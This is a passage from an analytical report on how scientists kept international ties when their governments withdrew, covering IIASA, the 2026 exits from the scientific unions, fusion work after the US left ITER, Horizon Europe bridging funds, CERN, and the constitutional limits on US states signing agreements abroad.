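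Security concerns about IIASA had begun to fade earlier in 1989, before the Berlin Wall came down in November. Early that year, one official said that about fifty people from the Department of Defense used to turn up to argue against IIASA whenever it was on the agenda, but that this no longer happened. IIASA had also reconfigured its international computer connections and let two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspect it. McDonald could not establish which of these steps, if any, reassured Washington.

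The thaw was probably necessary, because the Academy had been asking for money since 1984 and had not obtained full funding while the Soviet Union still looked like a serious threat. But a thaw alone would not have put an institute as small as IIASA on the National Security Council's agenda by October. The Academy's deadline made officials choose, when they could otherwise have kept approving a few grants each year at little cost. Noordwijk then gave them a use for IIASA.

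By holding the seat, the Academy made it possible for the government to return later, but it also spared the government from deciding whether to give up the membership for good. For seven years, administrations could refuse to pay the dues and still have Americans on the council. The Academy got a clear answer from the government when it threatened to stop holding the seat.

If the Academy had given up in 1983, the government could presumably have rejoined in 1990 through another organisation, assuming IIASA still existed. IIASA would have had good reason to welcome American money, so keeping the seat may have saved only a few months of negotiation. The Royal Society, by comparison, did not resume its membership even after the Cold War ended. But Britain had no equivalent of Bush's plan for climate centres, and one country's experience is not enough to establish how much the gap in its membership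 mattered.

### The scientific unions in 2026

The United States belongs to many international scientific unions in the same way it belonged to IIASA. Each union brings together researchers in one discipline, and a national organisation, called an adhering body, holds each country's membership. On 1 July 2026 the NAS gave up US membership of the International Union of Biological Sciences (IUBS) and dissolved the committee that had managed it, according to the National Academies' *U.S. National Committee for the International Union of Biological Sciences (IUBS)*.

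It left the unions for physics, psychology and soil science on the same day, as other National Academies pages record: *U.S. Liaison Committee for the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics*, *U.S. National Committee for Psychological Science* and *U.S. National Committee for Soil Sciences*.

The NAS gave no reason in its notice on the biology union, but the cause was almost certainly the loss of NSF money. The academy had managed 18 such boards with NSF support, which the NSF was reconsidering by February 2026, according to *Uncertain Future for U.S. Participation in International Scientific Disciplinary Unions*, an article by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies. All the boards were preparing for large cuts. A National Academies leaflet also says the United States belonged to the biology union through the NAS with NSF support.

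Why the NSF changed its policy is less clear. FABBS listed several theories: uncertainty over federal science budgets, a turn towards isolationism, and the reorganisation of both the NSF and the NAS. The biologists lost their membership without a public debate they could join, whereas in 1982 Keyworth had put his reasons in a letter, Congress had debated them, and IIASA's supporters knew whom to lobby.

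The crystallographers, who study how atoms are arranged in solids, did find a successor. Ferrara, Keefe and Guzei explain in *What is the American Union of Crystallography (AUC)?* that the NAS stopped representing the country in the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) on 1 January 2026 because the NSF decided not to fund their US committee. They wrote that the NSF had ended its central funding through the NAS but would still support other national committees directly. The three had been the committee's officers, and they set up a non-profit, the American Union of Crystallography (AUC), with themselves as its officers.

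The US division of the American Crystallographic Association drew up new rules under which the AUC would hold the membership and the division would choose the AUC's members, according to the association's *USND Amended Bylaw Vote*. The membership could not simply go to the association, because it represents Canada as well as the United States and its US division is not a separate legal entity.

The crystallography union made the handover easy, as IIASA's council had done in 1982. In September 2025 its executive committee recognised the AUC on an interim basis, from the day the NAS was due to leave until the union's general assembly in August 2026. The committee then recommended that the assembly approve the change. The agenda in IUCr's *General Assembly Papers 2026 Revision 3* (2026) lists this as a change of the American member's name, not as a new application, so the United States did not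 have to join again.

Biologists had no equivalent of the AUC. The NAS named no successor for the biology union (IUBS), and no American society appears to have taken over the membership since. The union's rules would not have prevented this, since it accepts a country's main academy, its research council or a similar institution, and a biological society holds Chile's membership. *Territorial Members*, a list from the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics, shows that physical societies likewise represent Germany, Britain and Canada in that union.

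Dues are unlikely to be the main obstacle either, if the crystallography union is typical. Its members paid a total of $214,270 in 2025, about a ninth of what the Soviet member alone paid IIASA in 1983, even before allowing for inflation. It is harder to create an organisation that will do the work year after year, or to persuade an existing one to do it. FABBS reported that each discipline was looking for its own solution. The crystallographers had a committee willing to become a non-profit, and they hoped to take over funds the NAS had been holding for their field. The new body had tax-exempt status four months before the NAS left.

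The US membership of IIASA has since moved closer to the government. The National Academy of Sciences (NAS) took it back from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2003, and the National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* still described the NAS as the member in February 2026. By November 2026, IIASA named the National Science Foundation as both the source of the US contribution and the national member organisation.

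The new arrangement may be simpler to run, and it has kept the United States in an institute that it might otherwise have left along with the scientific unions. But the NSF is a federal agency and would have to obey an order like the January memorandum, whereas in 1982 the White House could only suggest that the member leave. If the NSF then withdrew, a private academy that wanted to continue the membership would again need IIASA's council to accept it.

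## Laboratory and university ties during national ruptures

The American Academy held the US seat at IIASA when the government would not pay for it. In other cases nobody held the seat, and researchers had to keep up foreign ties another way. American fusion scientists used technical working groups, while British and Swiss researchers relied on money from their own governments. Spanish and Russian physicists kept working at CERN through teams and institutes that CERN still accepted. During the Cold War, an American environmental group signed its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

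### Fusion laboratories after the US left ITER

ITER is an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. The United States worked on the design with the European Union, Japan and Russia until 1998, when Congress made it withdraw. By then the projected cost had passed $8 billion and construction was years away, according to the American Institute of Physics. US spending on fusion had also fallen, from $365 million in fiscal year 1995 to $225 million in 1997, according to a National Research Council letter to the Department of Energy (2002). Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003) dates the exit to 1999, perhaps because Congress acted through that fiscal year's budget.

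Tokamak physicists from the four parties had been comparing results in ITER's expert groups, so the Americans lost their places when their government left ITER. From 1999 they attended "Preparatory Meetings", which covered the same science but left out ITER-specific work, as Fusion Power Associates' *International Tokamak Activity Initiated* (2001) explains. In 2001, after more than two years of discussion, the four parties replaced these meetings with the International Tokamak Physics Activity (ITPA), in which the United States was a full participant.

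The ITPA had seven topical groups, on subjects such as diagnostics and the plasma edge. Each party could appoint up to five scientists to each group, so the Americans had at most 35 official places, though other scientists could attend the meetings. Members pooled experimental data in an agreed format, maintained databases and tested models against results. *International Tokamak Physics Activity (ITPA)* (Stambaugh, 2006) reproduced the charter of September 2001, which listed the ITER design among the uses of this work. American scientists were therefore contributing to ITER again through the ITPA, which their government had not left.

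Americans working for the International Tokamak Physics Activity (ITPA) needed no new treaty, because the United States already had bilateral agreements with Japan, Russia and the European Union. They didn't need private money either, because the fusion office at the Department of Energy paid for their work and counted it as part of the official US programme. Anne Davies, who ran the fusion programme there, explained that the work was called "voluntary" only because no party had promised a fixed amount of effort. She objected to the common belief that the word meant the work was a sideline.

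The laboratories were not strictly substitutes, because one part of the government was paying scientists to keep up with the reactor project's physics after another part had left the project. The Department of Energy could presumably have ended the contact by telling its programme managers to stop funding it. The ITPA is good evidence that a government can leave a project without cutting off its researchers, but it doesn't show that a national laboratory could defy a government that wanted the contact to end.

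In November 2002 the ITPA's coordinators met the heads of the world's tokamak programmes at MIT to plan joint experiments. Each tokamak has a fixed size, so physicists compare matched experiments on different machines to predict how plasma will behave in a larger one. According to Stambaugh, the topical groups proposed a list of experiments each year, and each programme leader marked an experiment red if their machine was committed to it, green if they would probably do it and blue if they probably would not. Nobody could force a laboratory to honour a commitment, but the system grew to include nearly every tokamak. Most of this happened after the US returned, only two months after the MIT meeting.

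The working groups preserved the physics much better than the engineering. The National Research Council found that US scientists had made notable advances in theory and in small and medium-sized experiments, but that the technology programme had almost disappeared. Many of the technical steps needed before building a reactor like ITER had taken place abroad, where the largest machines also were. The withdrawal was not the only cause, because the budget cuts had begun before it. But attending meetings could not replace the engineering work, since prototype components require factories and contracts.

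The remaining partners also redesigned ITER without the United States, reducing the estimated cost to about $5 billion, and began negotiating over where to build it. In September 2002 Raymond Orbach, head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, asked the National Research Council for urgent advice on whether to return. He warned that the country had to enter the negotiations soon to influence how the partners divided the work. The council recommended that the United States insist on access to all of ITER's data, the right to propose and carry out experiments, and a role in making its high-technology components, none of which ITPA membership guaranteed.

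President George W. Bush authorised the US return to ITER on 30 January 2003. Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003) credited the recommendations of fusion scientists, the National Research Council and the Department of Energy, and especially Orbach's lobbying. The forum has continued, and its coordinating committee approved a new charter in December 2025 under a new name, the International Tokamak Physics and Engineering Activity, or ITPEA (2025).

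### How Britain and Switzerland paid for their researchers

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Countries outside the EU can join through association, in which they pay a contribution and their researchers can compete for EU grants. Britain left the EU in 2020 and did not become associated until 1 January 2024. Switzerland, which has never been an EU member, was associated with the previous programme, but the EU downgraded its status in 2021 after the Swiss government broke off talks on the two sides' wider relationship.

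Neither country had yet joined Horizon Europe, so neither withdrew from it. The effect on researchers was much the same, because they lost access to grants they had been winning for years. Unlike the US government in most of the cases so far, both governments wanted to take part and were willing to pay for their researchers in the meantime. They did this through bridging funds, which are domestic money that covers participation while a country is outside a programme.

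British researchers kept applying to the European Commission. If its reviewers selected their project, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) paid the British share without reassessing the proposal's quality. By 1 April 2026 it had offered 4,386 grants worth £2.2 billion. About half the money was for collaborative projects, and £820 million replaced grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists on merit. UKRI pays each grant over the life of the project, so it has paid out less than the total so far.

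The Swiss scheme had two parts because the EU excluded Switzerland from part of Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Implementation of the Swiss transitional measures for Horizon Europe*, about two-thirds of the programme areas stayed open to Swiss researchers if their government paid for their participation. The rest, including grants to individuals and collaborative projects in strategic areas, were closed, so Swiss agencies ran national competitions for these areas, some modelled on those of the European Research Council.

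*Transitional measures 2021–2024 for the Horizon package*, from the Swiss research secretariat (SERI), explains that parliament had set aside funds in 2020 for Switzerland's contribution to the EU. When the government could not pay the contribution, it spent the funds on its own researchers. A government that wants to rejoin can therefore afford bridging funds more easily than a foundation can, because it is saving the membership fee.

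| | Britain | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Years outside | 2021–2023 | 2021–2024 |
| Bridging funds | £2.2 billion offered by April 2026 | CHF 2.65 billion budgeted |
| ERC grants | Could compete; UKRI paid | Excluded; national competitions instead |
| Leading collaborative projects | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Association began | 1 January 2024 | 1 January 2025, by an agreement signed that November |

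Much of the collaboration continued. Swiss institutions took part in 2,269 projects from the 2021–2024 calls and worked with partners in 133 countries, according to SERI's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2025). In 2022 Newcastle University joined a European project to make hydrogen from dirty water and led its work on membranes. The partners' technology resulted in a Swiss spin-off company and a patent application, and a follow-on project won €4 million in 2024.

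Sources differ on what British researchers could not do. Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026) states that they could neither lead consortia nor hold ERC grants. The UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024* lists only two general restrictions: they could not coordinate projects in Pillar 2, the part of the programme for large collaborations, or receive the ERC's small "proof of concept" grants. The accounts are compatible if "hold" means formally receive, because British scientists could win the ERC's competition but their grants came from UKRI.

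Money did not prevent a large fall in British participation. The most reliable measure is the share of eligible proposals with at least one British applicant, because the government counted it the same way throughout. This share peaked at 33.2% in 2016 and fell to 19.0% in 2023. It recovered to 24.1% in the first year of association, which the UK government described as close to the level at the end of the previous programme. If so, about nine points of the fourteen-point fall came while British researchers still had full rights to participate.

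British institutions coordinated 12.4% of Pillar 2 projects in 2015 but only 2.7% in 2020, although they were still allowed to lead them. Their partners had known since the 2016 referendum that Britain would leave the EU, and projects can last for years, so a British coordinator had become a risk. A funding guarantee could do little to reduce this risk, particularly when the government kept extending it for short periods during the prolonged talks.

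European reviewers don't seem to have turned against British proposals. The success rate of proposals with a British applicant was 19.6% in 2022, the highest of any year from 2014 to 2024. Weaker applicants may have stopped applying first, which would raise the average, and success rates may have been higher for everyone that year. Still, the loss appears to have come mostly from researchers who did not apply or were not invited.

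Since Britain's association with Horizon Europe, British scientists who apply alone have recovered much faster than those who need partners. Britain's share of funding in Pillar 1, which includes the European Research Council (ERC), rose from 11.0% in 2023 to 14.3% in 2024. In Pillar 2, which mainly funds collaborative projects, its share rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, less than half its peak. Science|Business reported in *Following a post-Brexit hiatus, UK researchers now lead MSCA and ERC funding* that by 2025 British researchers ranked first in funding for the EU's fellowship and training schemes and second in ERC grants. But in July of that year, the Russell Group of research universities put collaborative work at only 60–70% of its past level, according to Science|Business' *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group*.

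Part of the delay was practical, because Britain and the EU reached their deal in September 2023 and the first calls closed early in 2024, leaving researchers almost no time to assemble a team. For a year, Universities UK sent senior delegations to European capitals to renew contacts, with money from the Wellcome foundation. Older partnerships were quicker to revive. A supercomputing centre in Edinburgh had worked with one in Stuttgart for more than 20 years, and in 2025 the two won €10 million to give British organisations access to the EU's AI computing network.

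British companies have recovered less than British universities. The universities' share of EU funding for universities rose from 11.3% to 15.9% in a year, while the companies' share of EU funding for private companies rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%, still below its peak of 10.7%. Companies can presumably reassign staff more easily than university departments can, and they have less reason to wait for a programme to reopen.

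The size of the recovery depends on how one measures the years Britain spent outside the programme. Universities UK reports that Britain's Pillar 1 share rose from 8% to 14%, almost twice the increase in the official series. For 2021 to 2023, the government counted the money successful applicants had requested, including for projects that may never have begun, and warned that these figures are not directly comparable with later ones. The official series may therefore understate both Britain's loss and its recovery.

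Switzerland's return is too recent for a similar comparison, but the EU readmitted Swiss researchers in stages before the two sides signed an agreement. In July 2024 the EU agreed to admit them to the first three ERC competitions of the 2025 programme, according to a chronology from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. In April 2025 they regained access to calls on artificial intelligence, quantum technology and space (SERI, 2025). The two sides signed the formal agreement on 10 November 2025, and it applied from the start of that year. Swissinfo reported that Swiss researchers can coordinate projects again and that the country will pay about CHF 600 million for its participation.

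Bridging funds can outlast the gap they cover. UKRI issued more than 200 of its grant offers after 2024, the first year of association. In late 2025, Swiss researchers were still requesting money for projects from the 2021–2024 calls. The Swiss government had added CHF 75 million that June because it expected requests to exceed the budget. A country that bridges a three-year absence should expect to keep paying for several years after it returns, on top of its new membership fee.

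### Spanish and Russian physicists at CERN

At CERN, a physicist's access depends more on their institute than on their nationality. Teams from many institutes, including some in non-member countries, run each experiment.

Spain joined CERN in 1961, left in 1969 because of the cost and returned in 1983. During the country's fourteen years outside CERN, physicists at the Junta de Energía Nuclear, the state nuclear research centre in Madrid, continued to work with CERN teams on bubble-chamber experiments. A bubble chamber makes particle tracks visible so that a camera can photograph them. A small group could analyse the film in its own laboratory, so it could contribute without building expensive equipment or living near Geneva.

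Working with CERN while Spain was not a member became less practical as physicists turned to large electronic detectors, which took years to build and required each institute to pay for its part. Spain also had no vote on which accelerators CERN built, and Spanish companies were poorly placed to win contracts because CERN awards them mainly to firms in member states. When Spain rejoined, its government set up a special programme to expand particle physics. The ties of the 1970s had apparently kept a few groups active but had not sustained the field as a whole.

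Russia's case is different because CERN, not the researchers' own government, ended the relationship. CERN's governing council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 people at Russian institutes lost their place in CERN's experiments. Russian citizens who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay, so a physicist who found a post in Germany, for example, could continue with the same experiment. The experiment would keep that physicist's expertise, but the Russian institute would lose the researcher and its connection to the experiment.

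When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, it kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is an intergovernmental organisation, although it is on Russian territory and Russia pays most of its budget. Its scientists, many of them Russian, can still take part in CERN's experiments. Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, objected to this exception. The exception is hard to defend if the purpose of the break was to deny the Russian state any benefit from CERN, but CERN had few other ways to keep some contact with Russian physics without reversing its decision.

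As at IIASA, a legal form that governments had chosen decades earlier for other reasons determined who could continue. The Soviet Union and its allies founded the Dubna institute in 1956 as a counterpart to CERN, and its intergovernmental status gave it protection that a Russian university of equal scientific merit lacked.

### A private seismic agreement in 1986

By 1986 the US and Soviet governments had not held talks on a complete nuclear test ban for more than five years. The Reagan administration argued that it could not verify a ban because small Soviet explosions might escape detection. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near each country's main test site. The NRDC raised private money and recruited seismologists from American universities. By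 July the scientists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site.

The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985, so the team began by measuring background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the region's rock. The sites were quiet, and high-frequency waves travelled efficiently, which makes small explosions easier to detect and to tell apart from earthquakes. In September 1987 Soviet colleagues set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes for the scientists to record.

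The properties of the rock also mattered to a dispute about large tests. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y* from the magnitude *m* of its seismic signal, using a relationship of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the local geology. Rock under Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than rock under Semipalatinsk, so the same explosion produces a weaker signal in Nevada. An analyst who used Nevada's value of *a* for a Soviet test would overestimate the explosion's size. To illustrate, if *b* were 0.75 and the two sites differed by 0.3 units of magnitude, the estimate would be 2.5 times too high. American experts already knew they had to correct for this but disagreed about how much, and measurements from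 inside the Soviet Union helped narrow the disagreement.

After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the NRDC's American team to switch off their instruments during its tests. The stations therefore could not be used to check the tests that the two governments were arguing about, though they could show what a monitoring network would be able to detect.

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1990 they agreed on a verification protocol for the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The protocol provided for measurements at the test sites and seismic monitoring from stations inside the other country. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

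The NRDC had American instruments near Semipalatinsk two years before the official experiment, so when that experiment began, Soviet officials already had some experience of foreign scientists working close to a secret site. It is uncertain how much this influenced them, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government was becoming more open to inspection in general and in September 1986 accepted on-site inspections of military exercises in Europe. The project had less influence on how Washington chose to verify the treaty. US officials preferred to measure large explosions with a cable placed near the bomb and crushed by the expanding shock wave, and only a government could get a cable that close.

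### What broken ties cost science

The best evidence on the effects of cutting scientific contact comes from the First World War. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the war divided scientists into an Allied camp, a Central camp around Germany and a group of neutrals. The war interrupted journal deliveries and stopped international conferences. Allied scientists then boycotted German and Austrian colleagues, and the boycott formally ended in 1926.

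The economists first checked whether knowledge had stopped flowing between the opposing camps. After 1914, scientists cited recent research from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from opposing camps became less similar. The economists then compared scientists whose fields had relied heavily on foreign research before the war with scientists whose fields had relied more on research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison removes much of the effect of its general disruption.

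Scientists who had depended on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents, which suggests that technology suffered too. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the best 1% of research as for those who had relied on the best 3%.

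A modern rupture would probably do less damage to scientists' access to published research. In 1915 a physicist in Berlin might wait months for a British journal or never see it, but most new papers are now online even when governments are in conflict. Scientists would still lose access to their foreign colleagues' raw data, unpublished methods and equipment. The ITPA gave American fusion scientists a good deal of this access, and a Russian institute outside CERN can no longer get it directly. In fields where the leading laboratories publish little, the effects of a rupture might be closer to those of 1914.

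Since 2022 Russian scientists appear to have written fewer papers with colleagues in the United States and Germany, and a larger share with partners in China and India. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of this change. A paper can take years to appear, so some published in 2023 reported work finished before the invasion of Ukraine. Emigration also affects the figures. If a Russian physicist moves to Germany and keeps working with the same German colleague, their papers may be counted as purely German.

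Publishing rules can also change a country's paper count when the research itself hasn't changed. For about a year after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the large CERN teams held back papers from journals because they could not agree on how to list Russian institutes. They eventually decided to name the scientists but not their institutes. Most databases assign papers to countries by institute, so some Russian contributions to these experiments would not have been counted as Russian, even though the physicists were still working on them.

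## Constitutional limits on states and federal countermeasures

The environmental group that put seismic stations near Semipalatinsk in 1986 could sign its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A US state would have had to be more careful, because the Constitution restricts states' agreements with foreign governments but places no comparable limit on private groups. In practice, governors can sign agreements abroad fairly freely as long as the agreements aren't binding.

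### Treaties, compacts and foreign affairs

Article I, Section 10 of the Constitution bars states from entering into a "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", even if Congress approves. A state may enter into an "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power, but only with the consent of Congress. The Constitution defines none of these terms. *United States of America v. State of California* (2020), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in the main case on state climate agreements, reviews how judges have interpreted them.

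The Supreme Court gave its fullest account of the treaties states may not make in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893). Its examples were military alliances, mutual government, the cession of sovereignty and general commercial privileges. Few state agreements resemble any of these.

Read literally, the Compact Clause would require Congress to approve even an agreement to share a snowplough across the Canadian border. The Supreme Court has instead required consent only for agreements that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. In *Northeast Bancorp* (1985), it listed four typical features of a compact:

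- it takes effect only if the other side acts too;
- it is limited to a region;
- it creates a joint body that regulates;
- no party can change or end it alone.

In an earlier case, *U.S. Steel* (1978), the Supreme Court asked whether an interstate compact gave states powers they would otherwise lack, handed sovereign power to an outside body, or took away their freedom to withdraw.

Both cases concerned agreements between states. The Supreme Court has never explicitly applied these tests to an agreement with a foreign government, but state courts have used similar reasoning. A North Dakota court upheld a drainage agreement with Manitoba in 1917, and a California court upheld a programme for returning children to Mexico in 1989.

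Federal law or federal authority can also displace a state law when the state has made no agreement. This is called preemption, and three Supreme Court cases define it in foreign affairs.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon law that let people abroad inherit from Oregon residents only if their own country gave Americans the same right and would not confiscate the property. In applying the law, Oregon's judges criticised communist governments. The Supreme Court ruled against Oregon even though the state had contradicted no particular federal policy.

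Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban because it took away some of the president's bargaining power.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe in the Nazi era. The president had agreed with Germany and other governments on a different way to settle claims on those policies. The Supreme Court held that his policy overrode the state law, although Congress had not written that policy into law.

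*Crosby* and *Garamendi* are examples of conflict preemption, which applies when a state contradicts an express federal policy. *Zschernig* is the model for field preemption, which can apply when a state enters foreign affairs where no such policy exists. The federal appeals court for California and other western states finds field preemption only if a state law both intrudes on the federal government's power over foreign affairs and has no serious claim to address a traditional state responsibility.

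A governor can therefore lead a trade mission, open an office abroad, join a WHO network or sign a statement of shared aims, but can't impose sanctions on a country or promise it military help.

### How often states sign agreements abroad

States sign agreements with foreign governments far more often than the constitutional text suggests. Scoville, a law professor at Marquette University, published a collection in 2025 of nearly 1,300 state commitments, the oldest from the 1940s. For an earlier article, *The International Commitments of the Fifty States*, he requested records from every major executive department in all 50 states and obtained hundreds of unpublished commitments. He wrote that states routinely maintain foreign relations. Many of the commitments appeared to serve national as well as state interests, but some were in tension with federal law or foreign policy.

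States have generally not had to disclose their commitments with foreign governments to Congress or the public, according to HeinOnline's page for the collection *U.S. State Commitments with Foreign Governments*. The 1,300 commitments in Scoville's research include both legal and political ones, so the total doesn't show how many are binding.

A binding agreement gives the other side a legal claim if a state breaks it, while a non-binding memorandum only records what both sides intend to do. California's recent climate memorandums use standard wording to stay non-binding. The State of California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with Denmark has a section headed "No Legal Obligations, Rights, or Remedies", and California's memorandum with Britain, signed the next year, contains nearly the same sentences.

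### The carbon market with Quebec

California's carbon market sets a yearly limit on emissions from large polluters, which must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. Since 2014, companies in California and Quebec have been able to use allowances issued by either government. The two governments also sell allowances at joint auctions, which had raised about $12 billion for California by early 2020. A non-profit company, WCI, Inc., runs the auctions and tracks who owns the allowances, but it makes no rules.

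In October 2019 the Trump administration sued to end the link, as the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California* records. It claimed that California had violated the Treaty, Compact and Foreign Commerce Clauses and had intruded on foreign affairs. Judge William Shubb ruled for California on the treaty and compact claims in March 2020 and on the foreign affairs claim in July.

The government called the agreement an "emissions treaty" and relied on a 2007 Supreme Court remark that Massachusetts could not negotiate such a treaty with China or India. Shubb dismissed this as a stray comment, since that case had involved no treaty. California and Quebec had formed no alliance or shared government, and each had kept its own targets and rules.

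The agreement also had none of the four features of a compact. California had changed its rules more than five times since 2013 without consulting Quebec, and the parties had promised only to "endeavor" to give 12 months' notice before leaving. Ontario had joined the link on 1 January 2018, elected a new government that June, and cancelled its market within weeks without notifying either partner. Ontario's exit was a warning to anyone relying on the link, but it helped California's case by showing that members could leave freely. The federal government replied that so much money was at stake that California could not realistically withdraw. Shubb held that a high practical cost of leaving does not make an agreement binding.

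The foreign affairs claim was closer. In the July order, also titled *United States of America v. State of California* (2020), Shubb considered conflict preemption first. The government argued that the link undermined its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and its search for a better deal. He answered that an intention to negotiate is not yet a policy that a state can contradict, and that the link was consistent with the UNFCCC, to which the United States was still a party. The government also argued that California's allowances could help Canada meet its Paris target. But only parties to the agreement can authorise such a transfer, and neither California nor Quebec was one.

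On field preemption, Shubb agreed with the government that the link went beyond a traditional state responsibility, because California's law was openly intended to encourage other countries to act. But the government also had to show that the link intruded on its power over foreign affairs, and it produced no evidence of harm. In *Crosby*, by contrast, allies had protested to Washington, and Japan and the European Union had filed complaints at the World Trade Organization. Shubb thought it a "distinct possibility" that other countries would deal with California instead of the federal government, but no one had shown that any had done so or would.

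The case left much unresolved. Shubb never ruled on the Foreign Commerce claim because the government dropped it. The government appealed in September 2020, but no appeals court appears to have decided the case, and a district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges. A later administration could also present evidence that the government lacked in this case, such as a record of California disrupting talks. California accepted that a future treaty could override the link.

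The US exit from the UNFCCC will also weaken part of the reasoning, because California will no longer be able to say that it is furthering a treaty its own country belongs to. Trump's January 2026 memorandum is a more definite statement of policy than a wish for a better deal, although it contains no instructions for states.

According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec*, hundreds of other cross-border agreements could become suspect if the Supreme Court struck down the Quebec link as a treaty or compact. It reports that most experts expect the Court to apply the tests it uses for agreements between states, which the link would probably pass.

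California's carbon market looks secure for now. The state has extended it from 2030 to 2045, and the first major lawsuit since then came from an environmental justice group, not the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Environmental justice group sues California over carbon market overhaul* (2026). The group objects that the state gave polluters new allowances without a proper environmental review.

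### California's memorandum with Britain

On 16 February 2026 Newsom and Ed Miliband, Britain's energy secretary, signed a memorandum in London on clean energy, carbon markets, transport and nature. It also covers research on artificial intelligence, quantum technology and fusion. The terms, published by the UK government as *UK–California memorandum of understanding* (2026), closely match the reasoning in Shubb's first order. Neither side's commitments depend on action by the other, each keeps full discretion over how to carry them out, and either can end the memorandum at any time. It creates no joint regulator and transfers no money.

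The memorandum lasts five years, but Newsom's term ends in January 2027. His successor could end it with a letter, and a departing side is asked only to try to give 30 days' notice. California can offer Britain cooperation on these terms without much legal risk, but it can't promise that the cooperation will continue after the next election, which is what a foreign partner would most want after a US withdrawal. A state that tried to promise this would come closer to needing the consent of Congress.

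Trump objected within hours. He told Politico that it was "inappropriate" for Newsom to make international agreements and for Britain to deal with him, according to The Independent's *Trump slates clean energy deal between Miliband and California governor*. In the published remarks, Trump insulted Newsom but made no legal argument and no specific threat against Britain.

According to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump slams energy deal between California and Britain, Politico reports*, a spokesperson for Miliband's department replied that Britain still worked closely with the US government and had signed similar agreements with other states, including Florida and Texas. The Independent counted 12 in all. Britain's reply makes it difficult to argue that a governor may never sign such agreements. Trump could still argue that California's memorandum is different because it supports the Paris Agreement,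 which his government has left.

Other governments kept signing agreements with California after Trump's rebuke. The state had already reached agreements with Chile, Colombia and Nigeria at COP30, according to Davis Vanguard's *Newsom Signs MOU with UK for Sustainable Development and Clean Tech* (2026). *Newsom Signs Clean Energy Pact With Spain at Climate Week NYC* (2026) reported an agreement with Spain in September. In November, the Governor of California's *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026) announced one with Portugal, and his *Following United Nations summit, Governor Newsom brings California’s climate work to Poland* (2026) announced one with Poland. The rebuke evidently didn't deter these three governments, but a government that decided not to sign would have had no reason to announce it.

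### Stopping a state without winning a constitutional case

Trump set out his approach to state climate policy in Executive Order 14260, "Protecting American Energy From State Overreach", in April 2025. He told the Justice Department to take "all appropriate action to stop" climate lawsuits, as Clark (2026) reported in *The Trump admin is trying to stop state climate lawsuits*. The order also named New York's and Vermont's laws charging oil companies for climate damage. An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state law, so CBS News' *Trump DOJ sues Minnesota over state's efforts to regulate greenhouse gas emissions* overstated the order's legal force when it described it as barring states from regulating energy beyond their authority.

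The department sued Michigan and Hawaii before either state had filed its planned case against oil companies. Both states filed anyway, and in spring 2026 two federal judges dismissed the department's suits because it had shown no concrete injury. The department still claimed success in Michigan, arguing that it had forced the state to change its planned allegations. That claim is self-serving, but a federal suit can change what a state does even if the state wins, because it takes up lawyers' time and gives opponents in the state legislature an argument for waiting.

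**Federal permissions.** California needs a waiver from the EPA to set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones. In 2026 the administration planned to have Congress cancel older waivers, along with some for lawn equipment, and California sued to prevent it (Guillén, 2026, *California sues to keep Trump out of its tailpipes*). Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers* reported the EPA's reply that the courts had no power to intervene. If the EPA is right, the federal government can end a state rule without a court considering whether the state had the power to make it. But Congress must agree to cancel the waivers, and Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

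A state can require its utilities to buy clean power, but it can't make a developer build in federal waters. The Trump administration has paid companies to give up offshore wind leases on both coasts. Democratic-led states have sued to undo the payments, according to Law360's *Blue States Expand Fight Over Trump Offshore Wind Buyouts*. Even if the states win, developers that have lost interest can still decline to build the wind farms.

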